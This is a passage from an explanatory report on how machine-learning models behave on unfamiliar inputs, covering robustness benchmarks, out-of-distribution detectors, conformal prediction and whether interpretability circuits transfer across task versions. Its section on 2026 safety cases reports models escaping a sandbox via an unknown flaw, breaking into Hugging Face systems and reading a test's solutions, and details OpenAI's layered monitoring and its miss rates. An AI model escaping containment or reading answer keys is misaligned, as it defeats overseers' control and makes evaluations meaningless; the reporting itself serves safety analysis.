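| Glitches | 70.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Light and dark squares | 97.2 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 23.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Shapes on top | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 21.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Patches on top | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| All six | 67.5 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 19.9 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

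A few years earlier, people were far better than networks at recognising distorted objects. Here the best model beat the best human by 12 points. Two general-purpose chatbot models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, beat the average human. These results are some of the best evidence for the view, because the models had probably never encountered these distortions.

EVA-G's lead comes entirely from the last three distortions, as the best human did better on the first three. Li and colleagues suspect that models sometimes succeed by using the background, since even the weakest patch distortion hides about two thirds of the object. A strip of water makes a boat easy to guess, but that clue would be missing if the boat were on a trailer. A high score here therefore doesn't guarantee that the model recognises boats in other settings.

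The results also don't show that web data is always the best way to broaden training. Two of the transformers had almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 85.4% and 85.5%. The first had trained on LAION's web images and scored 36.4% on LAION-C. The second had started with ImageNet-21k, a much smaller collection of labelled images, and scored 47.1%. The web-trained model also divided images into coarser patches, which may explain part of the difference.

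Another experiment shows how much training on the right inputs helps. A large transformer trained on billions of web images was right on 99.8% of the undistorted photographs but only 57% of the distorted ones. After Li and colleagues trained it on other photographs with the same six distortions, its accuracy on the original distorted ones rose to 88%. So the distorted images still contained most of the information needed, but the earlier training had not taught the network to use it.

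### Shifts where the line fails

On the tumour task in WILDS, Miller and colleagues found no clear linear relationship between accuracy on familiar hospitals and accuracy on a new one. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on the new hospital, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, so this shift closely resembles the medical scanner example. Pre-training on ImageNet did not restore the linear relationship. Adding strong artificial variation to the training images narrowed the spread but did not eliminate it.

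The line can also hide a trend in the opposite direction. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,800 models trained to detect disease in chest X-rays from four collections and tested on a fifth. The correlation between the models' accuracy on the first four collections and their accuracy on the fifth was 0.86. The researchers then searched the fifth collection for a large subset where the correlation was negative, and found one with 55,000 images, 77% of the total, where it was −0.60. Patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs were more common in this subset.

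A search like this could just pick out noise, but the researchers ran it on some models and checked the result on others. The pattern held even when the two groups had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the hardest images had a correlation near zero.

A correlation gives the direction of a trend but not its size. Suppose a newer model's accuracy falls from 70% to 69% on 77% of the images and rises from 60% to 80% on the rest. Its overall accuracy still rises from 67.7% to 71.5%. That would be an improvement for many purposes, but not for a patient whose disease the older model would have caught and the newer one misses.

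Such subsets varied greatly in size. In a collection of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation made up only 6% of the new images. Salaudeen and colleagues say in the preprint's abstract that the line is "often" an artifact of pooling different inputs, but in the published version they say that it "can be" one.

They also tested vision-language models without training them on these datasets. For these models, the correlation was positive even on the selected subsets, ranging from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against concluding that broader training kept these models from learning the shortcuts that misled the others, because both sets of images may have been new to the vision-language models, or both may have been in their training data.

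#### Are the benchmarks testing the right thing?

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that a benchmark with a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy cannot show whether models rely on harmful shortcuts. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford HAI, 2025) describes such a shortcut in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the patients had already received a chest tube, so a model could score well by detecting the tube.

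If patients at a second hospital also have tubes, a model that uses the shortcut will do well there too, and the results may lie on a line. But hardly any undiagnosed patients with a collapsed lung have a tube, so the model will miss the patients who most need a diagnosis. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues worked out that a benchmark can expose such a shortcut only if the connection between the shortcut and the right answer changes enough that relying on the shortcut does harm. Under those conditions, the results no longer follow a strong upward line.

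The argument is convincing for testing a model's reliance on a particular shortcut. But if the question is how often shortcuts do harm, dismissing every benchmark that shows a line would be circular. If researchers collected shifts as they occur in practice and most showed a line, that would be evidence that harmful shifts are uncommon. The benchmarks in use are not a random sample of real shifts, so nobody can say how common the harmful ones are.

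### Language models

The evidence is weaker for text than for images. The aggregation study includes a dataset of online comments that models have to classify as toxic or harmless. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained 710 models on it, from BERT to GPT-2, and found a negative correlation on about half of the comments in the new test set. These models are several generations old.

It is hard to separate familiar from unfamiliar data for a current chatbot, because its training data covers much of the web and outsiders seldom know exactly what it contains. A researcher who plots one test score against another may be comparing two familiar distributions or two unfamiliar ones, rather than one of each.

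Two papers from 2026 still treat distribution shift as an open problem for language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that large-scale pre-training has generally improved robustness, but cites evidence that long inputs and conversations with many turns remain difficult. An evaluation that uses short, single questions could miss both problems.

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) deals with changes that a language model cannot detect from the text. For example, patients at two clinics might describe their symptoms in the same words, but an illness might be much more common at one clinic, so the most likely diagnosis would differ. The paper shows that ignoring such hidden variables can lead to overestimates of performance in the new setting. Training on more text of the same kind would not solve this, because the missing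 information is not in the text.

A chatbot may understand an unfamiliar request and still respond unsafely. Better accuracy under distribution shift therefore doesn't show whether a model's training to refuse harmful requests also carries over.

### Average accuracy and rare failures

The line can be used to forecast average accuracy on shifts like those researchers have studied. A wildlife reserve that plans to install cameras in new places has good reason to choose the classifier that scores best on photographs from existing cameras. But to predict that classifier's accuracy in the new places, the reserve needs the constants a and b. Someone has to estimate them from labelled photographs taken in new places, or assume they are the same as for an earlier shift.

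Where the line slopes downward, the model with the best ordinary score is one of the worst on the new inputs. The ordinary scores alone cannot show whether the line slopes downward.

Rare failures hardly affect average accuracy. In a test with 10,000 images, a fault that occurs on 1 input in 10,000 lowers it by about 0.01 percentage points. Sampling error is about half a point for a model with 64% accuracy, so even the almost perfect line for ImageNetV2 could not expose the fault. Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, whether the model confuses two breeds of dog or misses a tumour.

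Broader training can make such failures less common, which is valuable even without a guarantee. If the scan reader's developer had trained the network on scans from every common make of scanner, it would probably have worked at the hospital. But a system that answers a billion queries a day can still fail many times after a tenfold drop in its failure rate.

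## The view that unfamiliar inputs can be caught during use

Even after broad training, some inputs will be unfamiliar, and some of those will cause failures. Engineers who build cars and aircraft handle this by guaranteeing a system only under stated conditions. They design it to detect departures from those conditions during use and switch to a simple, safe action. If the detector and the fallback work, the guarantee doesn't depend on how a network behaves outside those conditions.

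Suppose that a share u of inputs is unfamiliar, that the detector misses a share m of these, and that the network fails on a share r of familiar inputs. If the fallback is always safe, then

failure rate in use ≤ r + u × m.

At the hospital with the new scanner, u is 10%, and the clean test put r below 0.03%. If the detector misses 5% of the new scans, the failure rate is at most about 0.5%. If it misses 60%, the failure rate is at most about 6%. The developer can assume that the network gets every unfamiliar input wrong, but still needs to know m, the detector's miss rate, which is itself an error rate on unfamiliar inputs.

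### Operating domains for cars, aircraft and chatbots

The SAE J3016 standard defines levels of driving automation partly by the operating domain and the fallback. A level 3 car alerts a human driver to take over when it is about to leave its domain, while a level 4 car has to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, for instance by stopping at the roadside.

In aviation, ASTM F3269 describes a similar arrangement called run-time assurance. A complex function that nobody can fully certify flies the aircraft, while a simpler monitor checks values such as height and speed. If the aircraft gets too close to a limit, the monitor switches control to a simple backup. The monitor doesn't have to detect unusual inputs to the network, because it checks the state of the aircraft. Huang and colleagues describe the certification that car and aircraft manufacturers must complete before a product enters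 service, and run-time assurance adds a check during use.

Both arrangements need a domain that instruments can measure and a safe fallback. A car can measure its speed and the rain, but no instrument measures whether a chatbot's developer tested it on the kind of question a user is asking. A chatbot can fall back on refusing to answer, but that may be harmful if the user is describing a medical emergency. If an AI agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, stops halfway through moving a company's records, it could leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

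### Scoring how unusual an input is

When nobody can write down the domain, developers can try to infer it from the training data. An out-of-distribution detector scores each input and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Most detectors base the score on the network's confidence, the distance between the input's activations and those of the training data, or an estimate of how probable the input is.

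The usual confidence score is the largest probability that the network gives to any label, and a low value raises the alarm. A common distance score is the Mahalanobis distance. If e(x) is the list of activations in the layer before the output, μ_c is their average for training examples of class c, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together, then the score is

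d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ.

A classifier of cats and dogs might have two activations, which average (2, 0) for cats and (−2, 0) for dogs. Within each class the activations vary independently, with variance 1 for the first and 0.25 for the second. A picture of an aeroplane produces (2, 2). Its distance from the cats is 0²/1 + 2²/0.25 = 16, and its distance from the dogs is 4²/1 + 2²/0.25 = 32, so its score is 16, the smaller of the two. If the activations follow a normal distribution, 99% of cats are within 9.2 of their own average, so a threshold of 9.2 would catch the aeroplane. The classifier's confidence would not catch it, because the best classifier for these two classes uses only the first activation and gives the aeroplane the same 99.97% probability of being a cat as an average cat.

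The distance score worked because the network happened to compute a second activation that it did not need. If it had computed only the first, no detector could have used this layer to distinguish the aeroplane from the average cat.

A density score needs a separate model, trained to estimate the probability density p(x) of familiar inputs. A low density raises the alarm.

### Do these scores answer the right question?

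Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that none of these scores measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. Confidence measures how strongly the network favours one known label over the others, and distance measures how unusual its activations are. Training a network to tell cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane.

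One experiment used Mahalanobis distance to try to detect dogs as unfamiliar inputs to a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one, was 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5. The classifier's activations for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats.

Detectors based on confidence and similar scores did poorly on ImageNet. Li and colleagues set the thresholds so that the detectors accepted 95% of familiar images. Averaged over 14 networks and several test sets, these detectors also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar images. If such a detector screened a million inputs, of which 1,000 were unfamiliar, it would catch fewer than 400 of the unfamiliar ones and raise almost 50,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real.

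A less obvious problem with density is that it ignores how unfamiliar inputs are distributed. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar depend on p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x), and a model of familiar inputs estimates only the denominator. In an example from the paper, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution around 2, both with variance 1. A perfect density model gives −2 and 2 the same score, and its AUROC is about 0.86. Scoring larger numbers as more suspicious raises the AUROC to 0.92, but a developer would have to know that unfamiliar inputs tend to be larger.

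Several repairs helped only partly. Training the network to give uncertain predictions on a collection of outliers improved detection in most tests, but lowered accuracy on familiar objects in altered images by more than 10%. Adding an "anything else" class also had mixed results. A network trained with keyboards and porcupines as familiar classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", put bottles and cans in the "anything else" class but not hamsters. Larger networks trained on more data did better. But even for the largest, a simple classifier trained on activations from both familiar and unfamiliar images could not reliably tell the two apart in the hardest set, which limits every detector that uses those activations.

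A safety monitor needs to catch inputs that cause failures, which is not quite the same as catching inputs from a new distribution, the task Li and colleagues set for detectors. A model can handle an input from a new distribution safely, as when a chatbot succeeds on a new topic, and it can fail on an input from the old one. So some results that count against a detector in their experiments are acceptable in a safety monitor. For example, they scored it as an error when confidence was low on familiar photographs that contained several objects. But a doctor would want to know that a model had low confidence in its reading of a scan, even if the scan was familiar. Their language experiment is hard to interpret for the same reason. A model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another accepted as familiar over 95% of examples from SNLI, a different collection of sentence pairs for the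 same task, and it may have classified many of them correctly. It also accepted over 92% of examples from QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question. Those misses are more worrying, because the model had never trained on that task.

There is some evidence that networks' predictions become more cautious by default on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input.

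Developers can use the drift by choosing a loss for which the best constant prediction is a safe action. Suppose a network must name one of ten equally common diseases or refer the patient to a doctor, and scores 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for a referral. Naming the same disease every time scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so the best constant prediction is to refer everyone. If the network's predictions drift towards that constant, it will refer patients whose scans are unlike any it was trained on. But the drift is only a tendency, and exceptions include the many confident mistakes in the experiments of Li and colleagues and the two-node network, whose output falls without limit as its input rises above 1.

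### When detection is learnable

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when an algorithm trained only on familiar data can learn to recognise unfamiliar data. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), defines detection as learnable if a single algorithm approaches the lowest achievable risk as its training set grows, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a stated collection.

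If the collection includes every possible pair of distributions, no algorithm succeeds, because the two distributions in a pair can overlap. For example, the same email might come from a current user or a new one. Whether a filter should treat it as familiar depends on how often each group sends it, and the current users' email contains no information about the new group.

Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection is not always learnable. Fang and colleagues proved that, for ordinary fully connected networks, it is learnable in this case if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256^150,528 possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, and the theorem guarantees success only as the training set grows without limit. Fang and colleagues are more optimistic about unfamiliar images that clearly differ from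 the familiar ones in both content and style, but they conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that this theory is too pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, which requires one number of examples to be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, which allows the number to vary. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker definition. A developer may then have a method that works with enough data but not know beforehand how much is enough.

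### Algorithms that accept or reject a shift

In testable learning with distribution shift, the algorithm receives labelled examples from the old setting and a whole batch of unlabelled inputs from the new one. It either rejects the batch or accepts it and returns a prediction rule with a bound on its error.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks that predict a number. The error R of a rule is the square root of its average squared mistake. For a class F of networks and chosen small numbers ε and δ, each algorithm must meet two conditions.

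- **Soundness:** with probability at least 1 − δ, if the algorithm accepts, its rule h satisfies R(h, new) ≤ min R(f, old) + λ + ε, where the minimum is over all networks f in F.
- **Completeness:** if the old and new inputs have the same distribution, the algorithm accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Here λ is again the lowest combined error that any single rule in F achieves on both settings. If the best network's error on old temperature readings is 1 degree, λ is 2.5 degrees and ε is 0.1, an accepted rule has an error of at most 3.6 degrees in the new setting. Unlike the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, this one does not include D, the measure of how much the inputs have changed, because the algorithm tests the change and rejects if it matters too much. The bound does include λ, which the algorithm cannot estimate without new labels. If the right answers change while the inputs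 keep their distribution, completeness requires the algorithm to accept. The bound still holds in that case, but it may be too large to be useful.

Completeness also allows the algorithm to reject any shift, even a harmless one. An algorithm that rejected nearly every real shift would meet both conditions but be of little use.

The running times below assume that the inputs are bounded and that the training distribution satisfies a further technical condition. Each is multiplied by a polynomial in the number of input dimensions and the largest label. O omits constant factors, and Õ also omits logarithmic factors. The depth is t, which is 2 for a network with one hidden layer.

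| Class of networks | Running time as ε shrinks |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer of S-shaped nodes | polynomial in 1/ε |
| A single ReLU | 2^O(1/ε) |
| S-shaped nodes, depth t | 2^O((log 1/ε)^(t−1)) |
| Any nodes with bounded slope, depth t, k nodes in the first hidden layer | 2^Õ(k√k × 2^(t−1)/ε) |

For a network with two hidden layers, 100 nodes in the first, and ε = 0.1, the exponent in the last row is about 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. A large language model has thousands of nodes in each of dozens of layers. The algorithm also fits its own rule by a form of polynomial regression, so it cannot certify a network already trained in the ordinary way. So far, the work proves that an accept-or-reject guarantee is possible for simple networks, without assuming anything about how the new inputs are distributed.

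### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with networks of any size. It turns a network's single answer into a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one.

A developer first collects n calibration examples that played no part in training. Each gets a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the right answer, so a high score means the network did badly. For a permitted error rate α, the developer takes the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. Then

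P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof requires only exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration examples and the new example is equally probable. The new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it is among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. The proof doesn't depend on how good the network is, though a bad network produces larger sets.

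A scan reader can give a diagnosis when the set has one answer and call a doctor when it has more. But the 90% guarantee is an average over all patients. If the reader gives a diagnosis for 20% of patients, half of those diagnoses could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

A change of scanner breaks exchangeability, because the new scans were not equally likely to appear earlier in the sequence. Weighted conformal prediction restores the guarantee under covariate shift. It weights each calibration example by the ratio of its input's probability density under the new distribution to its density under the old one, and assigns the new input's weight to an infinitely bad score.

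In the scanner example, the ratio is about 0.9 for ordinary scans and 10,000 for scans from the bad scanner. Suppose all 10,000 calibration scans are ordinary, so their weights total about 9,000. When a bad scan arrives, its own weight of 10,000 is more than half the new total, so the threshold at the 90% level is infinite and the set contains every possible diagnosis. The guarantee holds because the method gives no useful answer, and a system can use that result as a signal to switch to a fallback. For an ordinary scan, the weights hardly change the threshold.

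This requires the right ratios. A developer can estimate them from unlabelled scans in the new hospital, but a wrong estimate weakens the guarantee.

### Reshaping the test set

Detectors that judge one input at a time can miss a change in how often each kind of input occurs. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of daytime images and 5% of night images. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its error rate is 3%. If 90% of the images it receives in use are taken at night, its error rate is 4.6%, even though every image is of a familiar kind.

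In *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift*, Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023) propose a way to update the test result without collecting or labelling the new images. During use, the device records only how often each chosen node's activation falls into each of several ranges. An optimisation program then removes as few images as possible from the original test set to bring the proportion in every range within ε of the proportion seen in use. The developer recomputes the network's performance on the remaining images.

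Cheng and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, with 20 nodes near the output and ε = 0.01. They made sevens, eights and nines much more common in the test set than in 5,300 images representing the inputs seen in use. After they removed images from the test set, most of the resulting sets had proportions of digits closer to those in use. Finding the images to remove commonly took less than 15 minutes on a laptop. The published results compare the proportions of digits but don't report how accurate the new performance estimates were, which a safety engineer needs to know.

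The experiment was also an easy case, because only the proportions of the digits changed. Removing test images cannot add a kind of image that the test set lacked. The program matches each node separately, so two sets of inputs could match on every node and still differ in which features occur together. In the three-feature example of superposition, such combinations caused the errors.

### Monitoring in the safety cases of 2026

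Developers of the largest models have no precise operating domain to monitor, so they mostly watch what the model does. OpenAI's September statement on safety cases covers only reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. The approach combines training for aligned behaviour with containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI calls for live monitoring that misses few misaligned actions, and for a system that can alert a person on call and automatically pause the affected run. Pausing a training run is a safer fallback than stopping a car on a motorway.

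In November, OpenAI wrote that it relies more on monitoring and sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. It trains frontier models without live internet access. A sandbox is the closest equivalent here to an operating domain, though it limits what the model can access rather than which inputs it receives.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox during a cybersecurity test by using a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. They then broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and read the test's solutions. In August, OpenAI explained that its monitoring had focused on the activities it considered riskiest, which were internal use of its frontier models and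 frontier training runs. The incident happened during an evaluation, so it fell outside that focus.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how OpenAI has since extended its monitoring and arranged it in layers. Probes screen activity first. An AI reviewer examines the conversations and tool use they flag, and an investigating agent looks into whatever the reviewer flags. The most sensitive activity, including frontier training runs, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. The reviewer also gets a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag.

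The random sample is useful for estimating the miss rate m on current activity, but it is unlikely to stop a rare event because it includes any particular missed case only 5% of the time. There would have to be 59 missed cases for the sample to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and its teams should then pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after a concern arises. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the cost of the computation it covers.

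OpenAI has tested its monitors by replaying past incidents. In July, it reported that a new monitor for long-running sessions caught considerably more of a model's earlier misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. The Tribune reports that in a later simulation of the Hugging Face incident, the upgraded system could have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. These replays show that the monitors can catch a repeat of something their designers already knew about. A new escape in September is better evidence because it was not a replay. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But this is a single case, and nobody can count the incidents that no monitor flagged.

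Behaviour monitors don't need to detect whether an input is unfamiliar, but they have to recognise harmful behaviour in whatever form it takes. Most are also neural networks, so an unusual transcript can be out-of-distribution for the monitor as well as for the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that fully implementing OpenAI's plan would be a great improvement on current practice, but did not know whether it would be enough.

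On 30 November, OpenAI proposed common limits on how capable AI systems may become. The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI chose this criterion because it has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. A monitor's miss rate may therefore be higher on the next model than on the current one.

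## Do different inputs use different mechanisms?

An explanation of how a model works applies to untested inputs only if the model uses the same mechanism on them. Researchers disagree about how often models do this. In 2026, one group found that a circuit discovered on one version of a task often fails to explain the model on another version. Another group found that circuits discovered on different inputs can look very different and still do the same thing.

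### How researchers find a circuit

The most studied example is a task called indirect object identification, in which a language model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a three-step algorithm for this: find all the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Researchers have matched these steps to attention heads in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. *CircuitKIT* (2026) lists several types of head, including duplicate-token heads, which detect the repeated name; S-inhibition heads, which keep later heads from attending to it; and name-mover heads, which copy the remaining name to the output.

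Researchers find such heads by activation patching, which takes three runs of the model.

1. They run the original prompt and store all the activations.
2. They run a corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant information, for example with a third name in place of the second "John".
3. They run the original prompt again, but replace one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run.

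If the model's score for "Mary" now exceeds its score for "John" by less than before, the component matters for the task. The reverse procedure puts one original activation back into the corrupted run, to test whether that component is enough to restore the original answer.

Automated methods do this for the whole network, which they treat as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and other components, and an edge connects two components when one takes the other's output as input. One method, ACDC, patches each edge in turn and removes it if the output changes by less than a set amount. A faster method, EAP-IG, estimates the effect of every edge from gradients, averages the estimates over all the examples and keeps the edges with the highest averages.

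To check a circuit, researchers patch everything outside it and measure its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty)).

Here m is the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds the wrong answer's, and "empty" means the model with the circuit disabled as well. If m is 4 for the full model, −1 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 4/5 = 0.8. Researchers usually accept a circuit at about this level. Faithfulness exceeds 1 if the circuit does better than the full model, and it can also fall below 0.

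Every step depends on a set of example prompts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses an equal mix of prompts that name the giver first and prompts that name the receiver first, and keeps only those the model gets right. Averaging over this mix assumes that the model handles both orders the same way.

The three-step algorithm also covers only some prompts. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out that the algorithm assumes the giver's name appears twice and the receiver's once. If the prompt also contains "Mary was happy", both names appear twice and the algorithm doesn't determine an answer. With one more sentence about Mary, discarding the most repeated name would give "John", which is wrong. Confirming the algorithm on standard prompts therefore doesn't show what the model does with these.

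### Early warnings

Even before researchers could find circuits automatically, they had reason to be careful about explaining a neuron from a single dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied what single neurons in BERT represent by looking at the sentences that activate them most. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they were about dated events, such as a pilot ramming a bomber in September 1940. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Using any one of these collections alone would have led to a clear but misleading explanation of the neuron.

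The researchers then had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron and in 14% of randomly chosen sets. But neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of sentences. Random directions in activation space also seemed meaningful, with a pattern in 82% of sets, so a clear pattern was not evidence that the model had learned to use that direction.

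Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the geometry of BERT's activations, in which similar sentences sit close together and each collection occupies its own part of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and resemble one another, but which sentences these are depends on the collection. Some directions did have a more general meaning. For about a quarter of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose within one collection. This happened in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages for only 7.4% of pairs.

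Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a similar problem with explanations of whole models. They trained transformers on balanced brackets and on code completion, then simplified the models' internal representations by reducing their dimensions or clustering them. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on familiar inputs than on tests that combined familiar elements in new ways. On those tests, sometimes the original succeeded where the simplified version failed, and sometimes the simplified version did better. In both cases, a developer who studied the simplified model would have mispredicted the original's behavior.

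In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for the inputs on which known circuits differ most from the full model. One circuit names the next parameter in a function's documentation. In one of its worst cases, the full model correctly gave "node", but the circuit gave "file", a name that appeared only in the corrupted prompt. So on that input, the model depended on some information from outside the circuit. A circuit for comparing numbers did better. Even on one of its worst inputs, "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", the circuit and the full model both ranked "95" first. The circuit for identifying indirect objects is highly faithful on average but can fail systematically on harmless inputs.

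### Circuits for different versions of a task

The most direct evidence that models switch mechanisms comes from *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026). They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the grammar, difficulty or subject matter but keeping the rule for the right answer the same. For example, they used three people instead of two, or single letters instead of names. They then compared the versions in pairs. They found a circuit for each version from 600 prompts and tested whether that circuit was about as faithful on the other version as the other version's own circuit. They used GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, though not every model could do every task.

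| Task | Pairs of versions | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must say what one of the boxes contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The circuits for these two positions also shared fewer edges than the circuits for neighbouring positions did. A researcher who tested only questions about the first item would have missed the drop in faithfulness.

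About three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Across the other three tasks combined, circuits transferred in both directions for 15 of 35 pairs, in one direction for 16, and in neither for 4.

One-way transfer also doesn't prove that the model uses two mechanisms. In Llama, for example, a circuit found mainly on sums of three numbers also explained sums of two, while a circuit for sums of two did not explain sums of three. The harder sums may use everything the easier ones use, plus more. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred as their strongest evidence of different mechanisms. But the 86 one-way pairs are also a problem for anyone applying an explanation to new inputs, because the explanation may come from the easier version and fail on the harder one.

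#### High faithfulness from two mechanisms

A circuit can also be faithful on a whole dataset without describing a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama using an equal mix of addition and entity-binding prompts. The table compares the faithfulness of that circuit with that of the circuits found on each task alone.

| Circuit found on | Tested on addition | Tested on entity binding |
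|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mix | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was at least as faithful as the separate ones, but 15% of its edges came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit and 28% from both. Its faithfulness did not show that it was mostly two circuits combined.

Averaging can hide a rare mechanism. Suppose an edge has an effect of 1 on one example in 100 and no effect on the rest. Its average effect is 0.01, so a search that keeps only the edges with the largest averages will probably drop it. If those examples become common in use, the resulting circuit will no longer explain what the model does.

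Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by which edges matter for each one, then searching for a circuit in each group. In all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, this method mostly put the two versions in different groups, and in four of them different groups' circuits clearly explained different versions. Random groups showed a similar boundary in two of the seven. For the remaining pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping, so it can suggest where a model switches mechanisms but cannot yet establish that a model doesn't switch.

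### Circuits for rare and common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the form of the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. The models read five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and had to predict the target next. The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data, and added a control that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

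The circuits showed some signs of specialisation, but the band made little difference compared with the variation between repeated searches. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger than those for common words, and circuits from different bands shared fewer edges than circuits from the same band. In the largest model, the overlap (the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either) averaged 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands. Even two searches on the same band therefore produced circuits with only a little over half their edges in common.

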